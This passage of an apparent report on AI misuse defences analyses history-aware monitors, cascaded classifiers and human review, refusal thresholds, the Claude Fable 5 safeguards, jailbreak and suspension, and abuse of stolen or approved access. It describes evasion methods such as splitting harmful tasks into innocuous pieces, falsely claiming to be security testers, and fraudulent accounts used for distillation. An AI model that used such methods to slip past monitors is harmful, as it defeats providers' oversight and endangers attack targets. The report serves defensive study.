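The share of split tasks that the monitor missed fell from about 22% to 6% when it read the history while judging the agent's action. Pramod and colleagues tested nine models with both approaches, and all nine separated split tasks from harmless ones better when they read the history.

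Results also depended on what the monitor was asked to judge. The harmless conversations in the hijacking test also contained planted instructions, which the agent ignored. A monitor that judged the whole conversation reacted to the planted text whether or not the agent followed it. It gave its highest score to 63% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could separate them from the harmful ones.

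A small model that reads the conversation history can catch more misuse than a large model that reads single messages, and can cost less to run. On the main set of split tasks, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 caught 88.3% when it read the history and judged the overall intent, while the 27-billion-parameter version caught 83.6% from single messages. If running cost is proportional to model size and the amount of text read, the small model costs less for conversations of up to about 25 messages.

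Asking the monitor to reason at length before giving a score was a poor use of money. Gemma 4 wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, and its results improved only slightly. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much, and its results got slightly worse. Pramod and colleagues cite another study in which combining three different monitors produced 2.4 times the gain of combining three copies of one, which is consistent with different monitors making unrelated errors.

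Reading the conversation history did not reliably improve the timing of alarms. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the goal. For split tasks, with thresholds chosen on separate data, the single-message monitor raised a well-timed alarm in 33% of harmful conversations, and the history monitor that judged actions did so in 26%. Most of the other alarms came too early. The researchers examined 21 early alarms from three monitors and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. A provider might welcome a warning at that point, but a refusal would also affect people with a legitimate reason to draft such an email, including penetration testers.

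The benchmark has important limits because a language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and the attackers didn't adapt to the monitor. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for automatic refusals. If the false-alarm limit were 2%, five of the six results in the table would have no usable threshold. These monitors are therefore better suited to a stage where an alarm leads to another check.

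Rereading the history only when a single-message monitor finds something suspicious reduces the amount of reading, but it would miss many of the cases for which the provider needs the history, because someone who splits a task tries to make each message look harmless. If the monitor flagged 5% of messages in a conversation of 100, spread evenly, the total reading would be about 3.5 times that of single-message checks alone. Rereading the history at every tenth message instead would raise the total to about 6.5 times, including the single-message checks, but it doesn't depend on any one message looking suspicious.

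### Human review as the last stage

A person can weigh evidence that an automatic monitor handles badly, such as a contract or a customer's explanation, but a person's time costs far more than computing. If a share r of all requests reaches a reviewer and each review costs h, the cascade's average cost becomes

C = c₁ + e × c₂ + r × h

Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, and its monitors behave like Anthropic's final system. The probe escalates 55,000 requests to the second stage, which flags 500 of them. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged request and costs $40 an hour, each review costs $3.33. The table compares this arrangement with two that use human reviewers earlier.

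| What people read | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1,000,000 | 20 seconds | 5,556 | $222,000 |
| Everything the probe escalates | 55,000 | 5 minutes | 4,583 | $183,000 |
| Everything the second stage flags | 500 | 5 minutes | 42 | $1,667 |

Reading every request would cost 22 cents a request, or about $67 a month for a subscriber who sends 300, which is more than three times the price of a $20 subscription. Reviewing only the 500 requests flagged each day would take just over five eight-hour shifts a day and cost about $608,000 a year.

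Even then, human review may account for most of the cost of monitoring. Majhi and colleagues estimate that a classifier with 2 billion parameters costs $13.54 per million requests on rented hardware. Larger classifiers and longer conversations would cost more, but even at 100 times that price, screening all the day's traffic would cost less than reviewing the 500 alerts. A more expensive second stage can therefore pay for itself by sending fewer false alarms to reviewers. In this example, removing 100 false alarms a day saves $333.

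Some alerts will concern conversations in which the model refused. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on versions of their harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models, because of earlier messages. The monitor that judged overall intent often treated the refusal as evidence of bad intent. Reviewers may want to know about a failed attempt, but reviewing these alerts leaves them less time for cases in which the model did help.

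Reviewers usually work after the user has received an answer, so they can't prevent a single harmful reply. They can still stop a longer project by closing the account. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers, and each request has an independent 10% chance of leading a reviewer to discover the project. The chance that a reviewer discovers it at some point is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

This is too optimistic, because a disguise that hides one request will probably hide the next. The reviewer also has to act before the attacker has all 50 answers, and an attacker who can easily open new accounts may send too few requests through each one for a reviewer to recognise the project.

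## Setting the threshold between missed misuse and wrongful refusals

If a provider lowers the threshold at which its monitor acts, it catches more misuse but also refuses more legitimate requests. How low the threshold needs to be depends partly on how many answers an attacker needs, because an attacker who needs 100 answers gives the monitor 100 chances to detect the misuse.

### Harms that take many requests

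Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* bases a complete defence on this idea. Redwood wrote it when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, and assumed that attackers would keep finding jailbreaks. Its main example is a small group that wants to make a biological weapon but has no leading experts. The group would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which Redwood estimates would take hundreds of requests or more.

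In this proposal, the provider answers biology questions through a separate service. Automatic monitors score every request, and human experts might read the most suspicious 0.1%. Suppose that this catches only 5% of a skilled attacker's harmful requests. If each request is an independent chance, the probability of catching the attacker at least once in n requests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker |
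|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A monitor only needs to catch a misuser once, because the provider then bans the user and reports the case to the FBI. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful requests could therefore stop almost everyone who needs 100 answers. It would do much worse against someone who needs only a few brilliant answers. Redwood considers the possibility that one to 30 requests would be dangerous, and thinks so few probably wouldn't help an attacker much, but admits that disagreement on this point could matter.

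Honest users who send many requests are also likely to be flagged eventually. If the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a biologist who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A provider that automatically banned people at the first flag would soon lose most of its biologists, so Redwood has an expert read the flagged request before any ban. Meanwhile, the provider can pause an account that has several requests waiting for review.

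### When the 99.4% fails

The figure depends on the chances being independent, but a good disguise may work every time. These three cases have the same average detection rate of 5%:

| How the monitor's misses fall | Chance of catching someone who sends 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Every request has an independent 5% chance of being caught | 99.4% |
| Half the attackers have a disguise that always works, and the monitor catches 10% of the others' requests | 50% |
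| 95% of attackers have a disguise that always works, and the monitor catches every request from the rest | 5% |

Redwood proposes using several different monitors so that they are less likely to miss the same misuse. Some might read only the request or only the answer, and others a paraphrase. The system could also choose at random which monitors to run, so attackers wouldn't know which ones to fool. Attackers would have few chances to practise on the real service, since a failed attempt can end in a ban. They could still practise on an imitation built from downloadable models, so Redwood wants several red teams to try this. Each team would then attempt about 50 varied harmful requests on the real service. Catching nearly every team would be much better evidence than a detection rate measured on single requests.

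The risk also grows with the number of attackers. Each has about a 0.6% chance of finishing 100 requests uncaught, so among 200 attackers about one would succeed on average, and the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. Redwood proposes that the provider shut the service or strengthen its monitoring once the FBI has more than three open investigations. If attackers came one after another, the chance that one would succeed before the provider caught its fourth would be only about 2%. But the rule would help little if all 200 started in the same week, or if they shared a jailbreak that the monitors never caught.

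Bans also have to be hard to evade. With a 5% chance of detection per request, an attacker who opened a new account after each ban would lose about five accounts while getting 100 answers. That is a minor nuisance if an account requires only an email address. Redwood therefore wants the provider to ask for something like a passport, which makes a second account harder to open and prosecution possible. So even a defence that relies on monitoring needs the provider to collect evidence of identity before the first request.

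### Biology and cybercrime

Redwood treats cybercrime differently because the harm grows with volume. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that isn't far better than they are mainly makes their work cheaper. Redwood estimates that a provider might keep damage below $100 million by allowing no more than 100,000 criminal requests, or $1,000 of damage per request. If the provider banned accounts after an average of 20 such requests, criminals would need 5,000 accounts to reach that limit. The provider could keep a running estimate of the damage and introduce identity checks if it grew too large.

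This argument has weakened as models have improved. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A single answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software could do far more than $1,000 of damage. Some cybercrime therefore now resembles the biology case, with few requests and severe harm, while ordinary fraud and hacking still fit Redwood's description.

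### The price of each extra catch

Because so few requests are harmful, lowering the threshold soon causes many wrongful refusals for each harmful request caught. If 20 requests in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and refuses 0.05% of legitimate requests will block 18 harmful requests and about 500 legitimate ones, so about 3.5% of its blocks are correct. The table shows how a hypothetical monitor might behave at other thresholds.

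| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked, of 20 | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra wrongful blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 | – |
| 0.8 | 15 | 200 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

Where to stop depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering it if it is, and C the cost of refusing it if it isn't. Refusing does less expected damage than answering when

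p > C / (C + H)

If a wrongful refusal costs the user $1 and a harmful answer does $1,000 of damage, the provider should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds about one in 1,000. If a harmful biology answer does an expected $1 million of damage, the threshold is about one in a million, and many ordinary biology questions might exceed it. Nobody knows these amounts well, but the formula shows why a provider might sensibly set a much lower threshold for biology than for fraud.

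A classifier's score must be adjusted for how rare harmful requests are before it can be used as p, the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A request that scores 0.8 is then four times as likely to have come from the harmful examples as from the harmless ones. In real traffic with 20 harmful requests in a million, the same score means the request has about a one in 12,500 chance of being harmful.

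Lasting bans can justify a looser threshold. At 0.9, the hypothetical monitor catches only half of harmful requests, but it would have a 99.9% chance of catching someone who needed ten answers, if its misses were independent. A provider confident that its bans would last could therefore choose this threshold and wrongly block 50 requests instead of 500. Anthropic chose a strict threshold when it released Claude Fable 5.

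### The release and suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defenders. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model quickly, and that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session averaged 20 requests and each request was flagged independently, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about one request in 400 was flagged.

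Participants in an external bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Per-request monitoring could not have solved this problem, because a request for help with a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't reveal the sender's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether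 they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* adds, in support of the government's side, that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so if people could easily bypass them, the public version might be dangerous as well.

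Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that no leading developer could release new models if regulators withdrew a model over every narrow jailbreak. In a later, fuller account of Amazon's findings, Anthropic said the model had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one.

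Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results with other models, and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These tests make it unlikely that the reported answers gave attackers anything new. They don't rule out that someone could develop the technique further, although Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

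The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. That rate applies to one known technique, not to attacks in general. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It helped get the model back into use, but it probably gave little protection in return for the extra false refusals, because other models could already do what the technique had made Fable 5 do.

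### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model, so a request had to look clearly safe to get through.

The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks as well as against ordinary mistakes. Suppose dangerous requests normally score above 0.8 and the provider sets the threshold at 0.5. A disguise that lowers every score by 0.2 would get a request that normally scores 0.65 past the classifier, but that request is probably harmless. A dangerous request that normally scores 0.9 would drop to 0.7, and the classifier would still block it. To get that request through, the attacker would need a disguise twice as strong. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, had unblocked only requests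 in the margin.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
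| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the margin causes some mistaken blocks |

In the penetration tester's request about a login page, finding the flaw is low-risk if other models can find it too, but writing the exploit is high-risk. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation, so it directs users like the tester to its Cyber Verification Program.

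The boundary between high and low risk also depends on what other models can do, so it moves as they improve. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores them on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest of five ratings, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw.

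Amazon's technique would presumably get a very low rating too. Rating techniques this way is reasonable for judging the added danger, but it depends on thorough tests of other models, and a developer has an interest in finding that its competitors' models can do the same thing.

### Security professionals' objections

Complaints about false refusals began before the suspension. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who found that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post. According to AIChief, Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, complained that a request for secure code also sent users to the weaker model. He suspected that the filter mostly looked for keywords, though he thought its strictness was understandable so soon after release.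 Anthropic uses trained classifiers, but even these may flag almost anything that mentions security if the threshold is low enough.

Earlier models had similar problems. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves a change, for example. The classifier blocked the question as harmful cyber content.

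Security leaders objected more broadly to the suspension in *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Nearly 150 had signed it by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they pointed out that several other models, including a Chinese one, could do what had alarmed the government. The suspension took away a tool defenders were using to repair flaws without preventing attackers from switching to one of those models.

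Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work. She argued that no fix could remove the behaviour without making the model less useful to defenders. On Luta Security's website, she compares the suspension with 2013 export rules on "intrusion software". Those rules were so broad that they accidentally covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and exemptions took years to negotiate.

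Anthropic largely agreed with these critics about the suspension but defended its strict classifiers. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible, so a provider has to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, then use monitoring to find and stop those that succeed. It therefore required customers' data to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

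The company later reduced the number of blocks. In August, it rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology interventions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the September model had about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives early figures for Fable 5.2 in November, when cyber blocks fell by a further 60% and biology blocks by 40%. Combined, these reductions would put cyber blocks at about 16% of their earlier level and biology blocks at about 9%, but this is only a rough guide because Anthropic measured the changes on different sets of products.

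Some of the fall came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests that the classifier had correctly blocked under the old rules were now permitted. The rest presumably came from better classifiers, which can reduce false refusals without letting more misuse through. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The critics were therefore right that many of the June blocks were unnecessary, though Anthropic may not have been able to tell at the time which ones it could safely remove.

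The delay had a commercial cost. One company founder told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### Sending the request to a weaker model

A provider can make a strict threshold less disruptive by giving flagged users something other than a refusal. Redwood suggested sending suspicious requests to a model too weak to help with a weapon. Human experts might have time to read only the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, but the system could send the top 2% to the weaker model.

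Rerouting can lower the threshold because C becomes the cost of getting a weaker answer, while H becomes the extra harm that the stronger model could do. Suppose a refusal costs an honest user $1, a weaker answer costs 10 cents, and a harmful answer from the stronger model does $10,000 of damage. If the weaker model gives an attacker no help, rerouting makes sense once the probability of misuse reaches about one in 100,000, compared with one in 10,000 for a refusal. But if the weaker model's answer would do 90% as much harm, H falls to $1,000 and the threshold returns to one in 10,000.

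The safety of handing over high-risk requests therefore depends on choosing a fallback model that is weak in the relevant area. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 handed over. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports that Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The best fallback can differ between fields. By November, Fable 5.2 sent biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sent cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

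Rerouting works less well for experts, who are the people most likely to need the stronger model. It also lets attackers see when the classifier has caught them, so they can change the wording and try again. Redwood accepts this drawback and suggests looking for users who make repeated attempts and banning them.

Developers can also offer the stronger model only through a constrained product. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside Anthropic's verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws.

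### Weakening answers without telling the user

Fable 5 told users when it sent a cyber or biology request to another model. But at launch, Anthropic planned that if the system detected work on developing leading AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, and the safeguards would make the answer worse without telling the user. The methods, which Willison (2026) quotes from the system card, included changing the user's prompt, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and adding small sets of extra trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

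Hiding an intervention helps the provider, because an attacker who doesn't know about it can't easily test ways around it. But for a user the classifier has flagged by mistake, a hidden intervention is much worse than a refusal. A programmer who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, while one who gets a deliberately poor answer may build it into a product or spend days looking for a fault that the safeguard introduced. The provider also receives fewer complaints, which makes its false alarms harder to find.

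The plan drew objections within hours, including from people who usually support Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the plan "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse to act like monopolists. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to losing access without being told. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible cyber and biology filters and was consistent in doing so, but considered the hidden limits damaging.

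Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the release. It apologised, said it had made the wrong trade-off, and promised to make these safeguards visible too. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

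## How approved access is abused and what limits the damage

An approved customer often faces looser monitoring than an ordinary user, and so does anyone who steals or borrows that customer's access, or gets it by lying. In most of the published cases, attackers used commercial accounts with no special privileges. But a vetted customer can lose a password or key just as an ordinary user can.

### The contractor route to Claude Mythos Preview

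Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model too good at hacking for general release, so it offered access only to its partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, and to about 40 other organisations. The partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model on the day it was announced.

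According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a group of unauthorized users got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models. The group therefore never had to pass the selection process for Glasswing partners. The contractor needed access for its own work, but apparently nothing prevented its login from reaching a model unrelated to that work.

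The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and didn't use the model for hacking. Anthropic found no sign that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He said thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

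Anthropic later disclosed what may be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led the company to confirm that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. The month and the model match the earlier reports, although those describe borrowed credentials rather than a flaw.

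The disclosure also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of its own risk as of February from "very low" to "low". It had run 133 million chats on the same contractor platforms without its bioweapon filters, and it acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms in its February risk report.

### Stolen keys

Criminals had been stealing access to AI models long before Mythos. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports that Microsoft discovered one such operation in July 2024. The thieves were using Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses.

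Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected credentials that customers had accidentally made public. Some members built tools to get past the AI service's safeguards. Others sold access with instructions, and the buyers made non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. The accounts belonged to genuine customers, so stricter checks on who could open an account would not have helped.

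Microsoft revoked the stolen access and strengthened its security. In December 2024, it sued ten unidentified people and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. It named four of them in February 2025. After the seizure, suspected members of the group wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, which Microsoft presents as evidence of deterrence. The seizure may have deterred this group, but the wider trade continued.

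Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, several of which involve keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys during their break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and mixed the malicious requests with the key owners' legitimate traffic.

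A Russian-speaking group broke into the system that one vendor used for automated evaluations and took the vendor's keys for several AI providers. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. The safeguards around that model therefore held better than those around Mythos Preview had in April.

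Criminals can sell a stolen key or use it for computing that someone else pays for. The key also gives them cover, because the provider's records attribute everything they do with it to its owner. If the owner is an approved security firm, a reviewer who sees a request for an exploit may assume it is part of the firm's work.

### False claims of security testing

Attackers with their own accounts can instead lie about their purpose. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80–90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

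The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. Claude had only the operators' word that they were testers, whereas a reviewer could have called the supposed client.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack through its sustained activity. At its peak, the system sent several requests a second, which no human tester could do. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

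Vetting would not stop every such attacker, since some have real credentials. One hacker whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the hacker had also broken into and extorted. In a separate espionage case, one operator had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another. Evidence of skill could have helped either of them pass a review.

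### Thousands of false accounts

Users can get around per-account limits by opening many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it has repeatedly found Chinese AI companies using the model for distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but these companies were copying a competitor's model without permission.

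Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Many of these accounts belonged to commercial proxy services, which resell access that their buyers can't get directly. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

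Fraudsters had most often gained access through special routes for education, security research and start-ups, so Anthropic tightened its checks on all three. Other approval schemes could have the same problem, because a route that is easier for a student or a new company is also easier for someone pretending to be one.

The copying grew anyway. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which at its peak sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, which a busy coding agent might also reach. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

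Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole network. It has also built classifiers to detect this kind of copying, and it can require an account's owner to verify their identity if the system finds signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Only accounts that monitoring flags have to go through the identity check, so most customers avoid it.

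These measures sometimes only shift misuse to other models. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its researchers switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

A passed identity check does not guarantee that the verified person is using the account. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies also accumulated verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It got some victims to complete a genuine identity check and then took over the session.

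### Customers hidden behind a customer

An approved firm can become a relay if its customers reach the model through its product, so Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires separate approval for customer-facing work. The documented relays involve false accounts and companies that had not gone through such vetting. These cases show what a relay looks like but provide little evidence of how often approved products become one.

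Anthropic found that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some requests for its own Kimi models to Claude and showing customers Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In one request, a user whom Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. The user believed they were using Kimi. Anthropic could learn about the user only from the request itself, because Moonshot had invented the account details.

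A genuine company can also hide the people it works for. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write or rewrite their articles. The sites supported different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Because the agency was a real registered business, a check that only confirmed its existence would have approved it. Even after investigating, Anthropic couldn't establish which clients had ordered the articles. It banned the account before the sites attracted much of an audience.

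### How many bad approvals a programme can survive

Airports have the same problem when they give trusted travellers lighter screening. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, asked when such a programme would still improve security if terrorists tried to exploit it. In their model, the airport screens approved travellers less and uses the time saved to screen everyone else more thoroughly.

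Suppose that uniform screening catches 80% of attackers. A programme raises this to 85% for ordinary travellers but lowers it to 40% for approved ones. If a share q of attackers gains approval, the overall detection rate is

D = (1 − q) × 85% + q × 40% = 85% − q × 45%

The programme helps only while D is above 80%, which means that q must be below 5/45, or about 11%.

| Share of attackers who gain approval | Attackers caught, of 100 |
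|---|---|
| 0% | 85 |
| 5% | 83 |
| 11% | 80 |
| 20% | 76 |
| 50% | 62 or 63 |

The limit applies to the share of attackers who gain approval, not the share of approved users who are attackers. If 12 of 100 attackers got into a programme with a million members, the programme would do more harm than good even though more than 99.99% of its members would be honest.

These detection rates fit the curve that Jackson and colleagues use for the effect of extra screening:

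P = 1 − e^(−r)

Here P is the chance of catching an attacker and r is the effort spent on each traveller. An 80% detection rate requires an r of 1.61, while 40% requires only 0.51, so the airport has cut its effort on approved travellers by 68%. If about 21% of travellers are approved, the effort saved is just enough to raise r to 1.90 for everyone else, which gives a detection rate of 85%.

The curve flattens as effort increases, so a programme can gain less where screening is already good. With the same cut and the same share of approved travellers, the limit on q would be about 15% if uniform screening caught 60% of attackers, but 6% if it caught 95%.

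The number of attackers who gain approval depends on how many apply and how well the background check works. If the check rejects 70% of the attackers who apply, the programme in the table stays within its limit as long as no more than about 37% of all attackers apply. If it rejects 90%, every attacker could apply and only 10% would get in, just under the limit. But if the rejected attackers could apply once more with the same chance of success, the share would rise to 19%, and the programme would fail. A provider that lets rejected applicants try again should keep a record of earlier applications and look for the same person or documents under a new name.

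Jackson and colleagues found that broad participation by honest travellers also helps, because it leaves more time to screen everyone else. In one of their examples, 20 of 100 attackers get through uniform screening. If half the public applies and the check rejects 70% of attackers, the best programme lets through 8.9 when no attackers apply, 13.3 when a quarter do, and 19.6 when all do. If only 10% of the public applies, the benefit disappears when a quarter of attackers apply.

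The comparison with AI is looser because an airport can move staff from one queue to another, while loosening a classifier for approved customers doesn't make it more accurate for others. The provider gets the extra five percentage points only if it also lowers the threshold for ordinary users, which is easier once the experts it would hurt most have approval. If the provider leaves that threshold alone, every attacker who gains approval makes overall detection worse, and the provider has to justify the programme by the good that approved defenders do with the model.

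An approved attacker may also do more damage than an ordinary one, because approval can unlock a stronger model. If approved attackers who escape detection do five times as much harm as others, the limit on q falls from 11% to under 2%.

Schneier (2016), in *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*, quotes a later study of PreCheck, the programme that US airports actually use. PreCheck improved risk reduction by up to about 1% under most realistic assumptions, and made risk reduction worse by about 0.1% under the worst assumptions. Both effects are small, so much of the case for PreCheck rests on lower costs and shorter queues.

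### Limiting the damage

Each kind of abuse would leave different signs in a provider's logs. Some of the signs in this table come from the published cases, and others follow from how the abuse works.

| Abuse | Likely signs in the logs | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Work, hours or network addresses that don't match the owner's past use | Short-lived credentials, quick revocation of the key |
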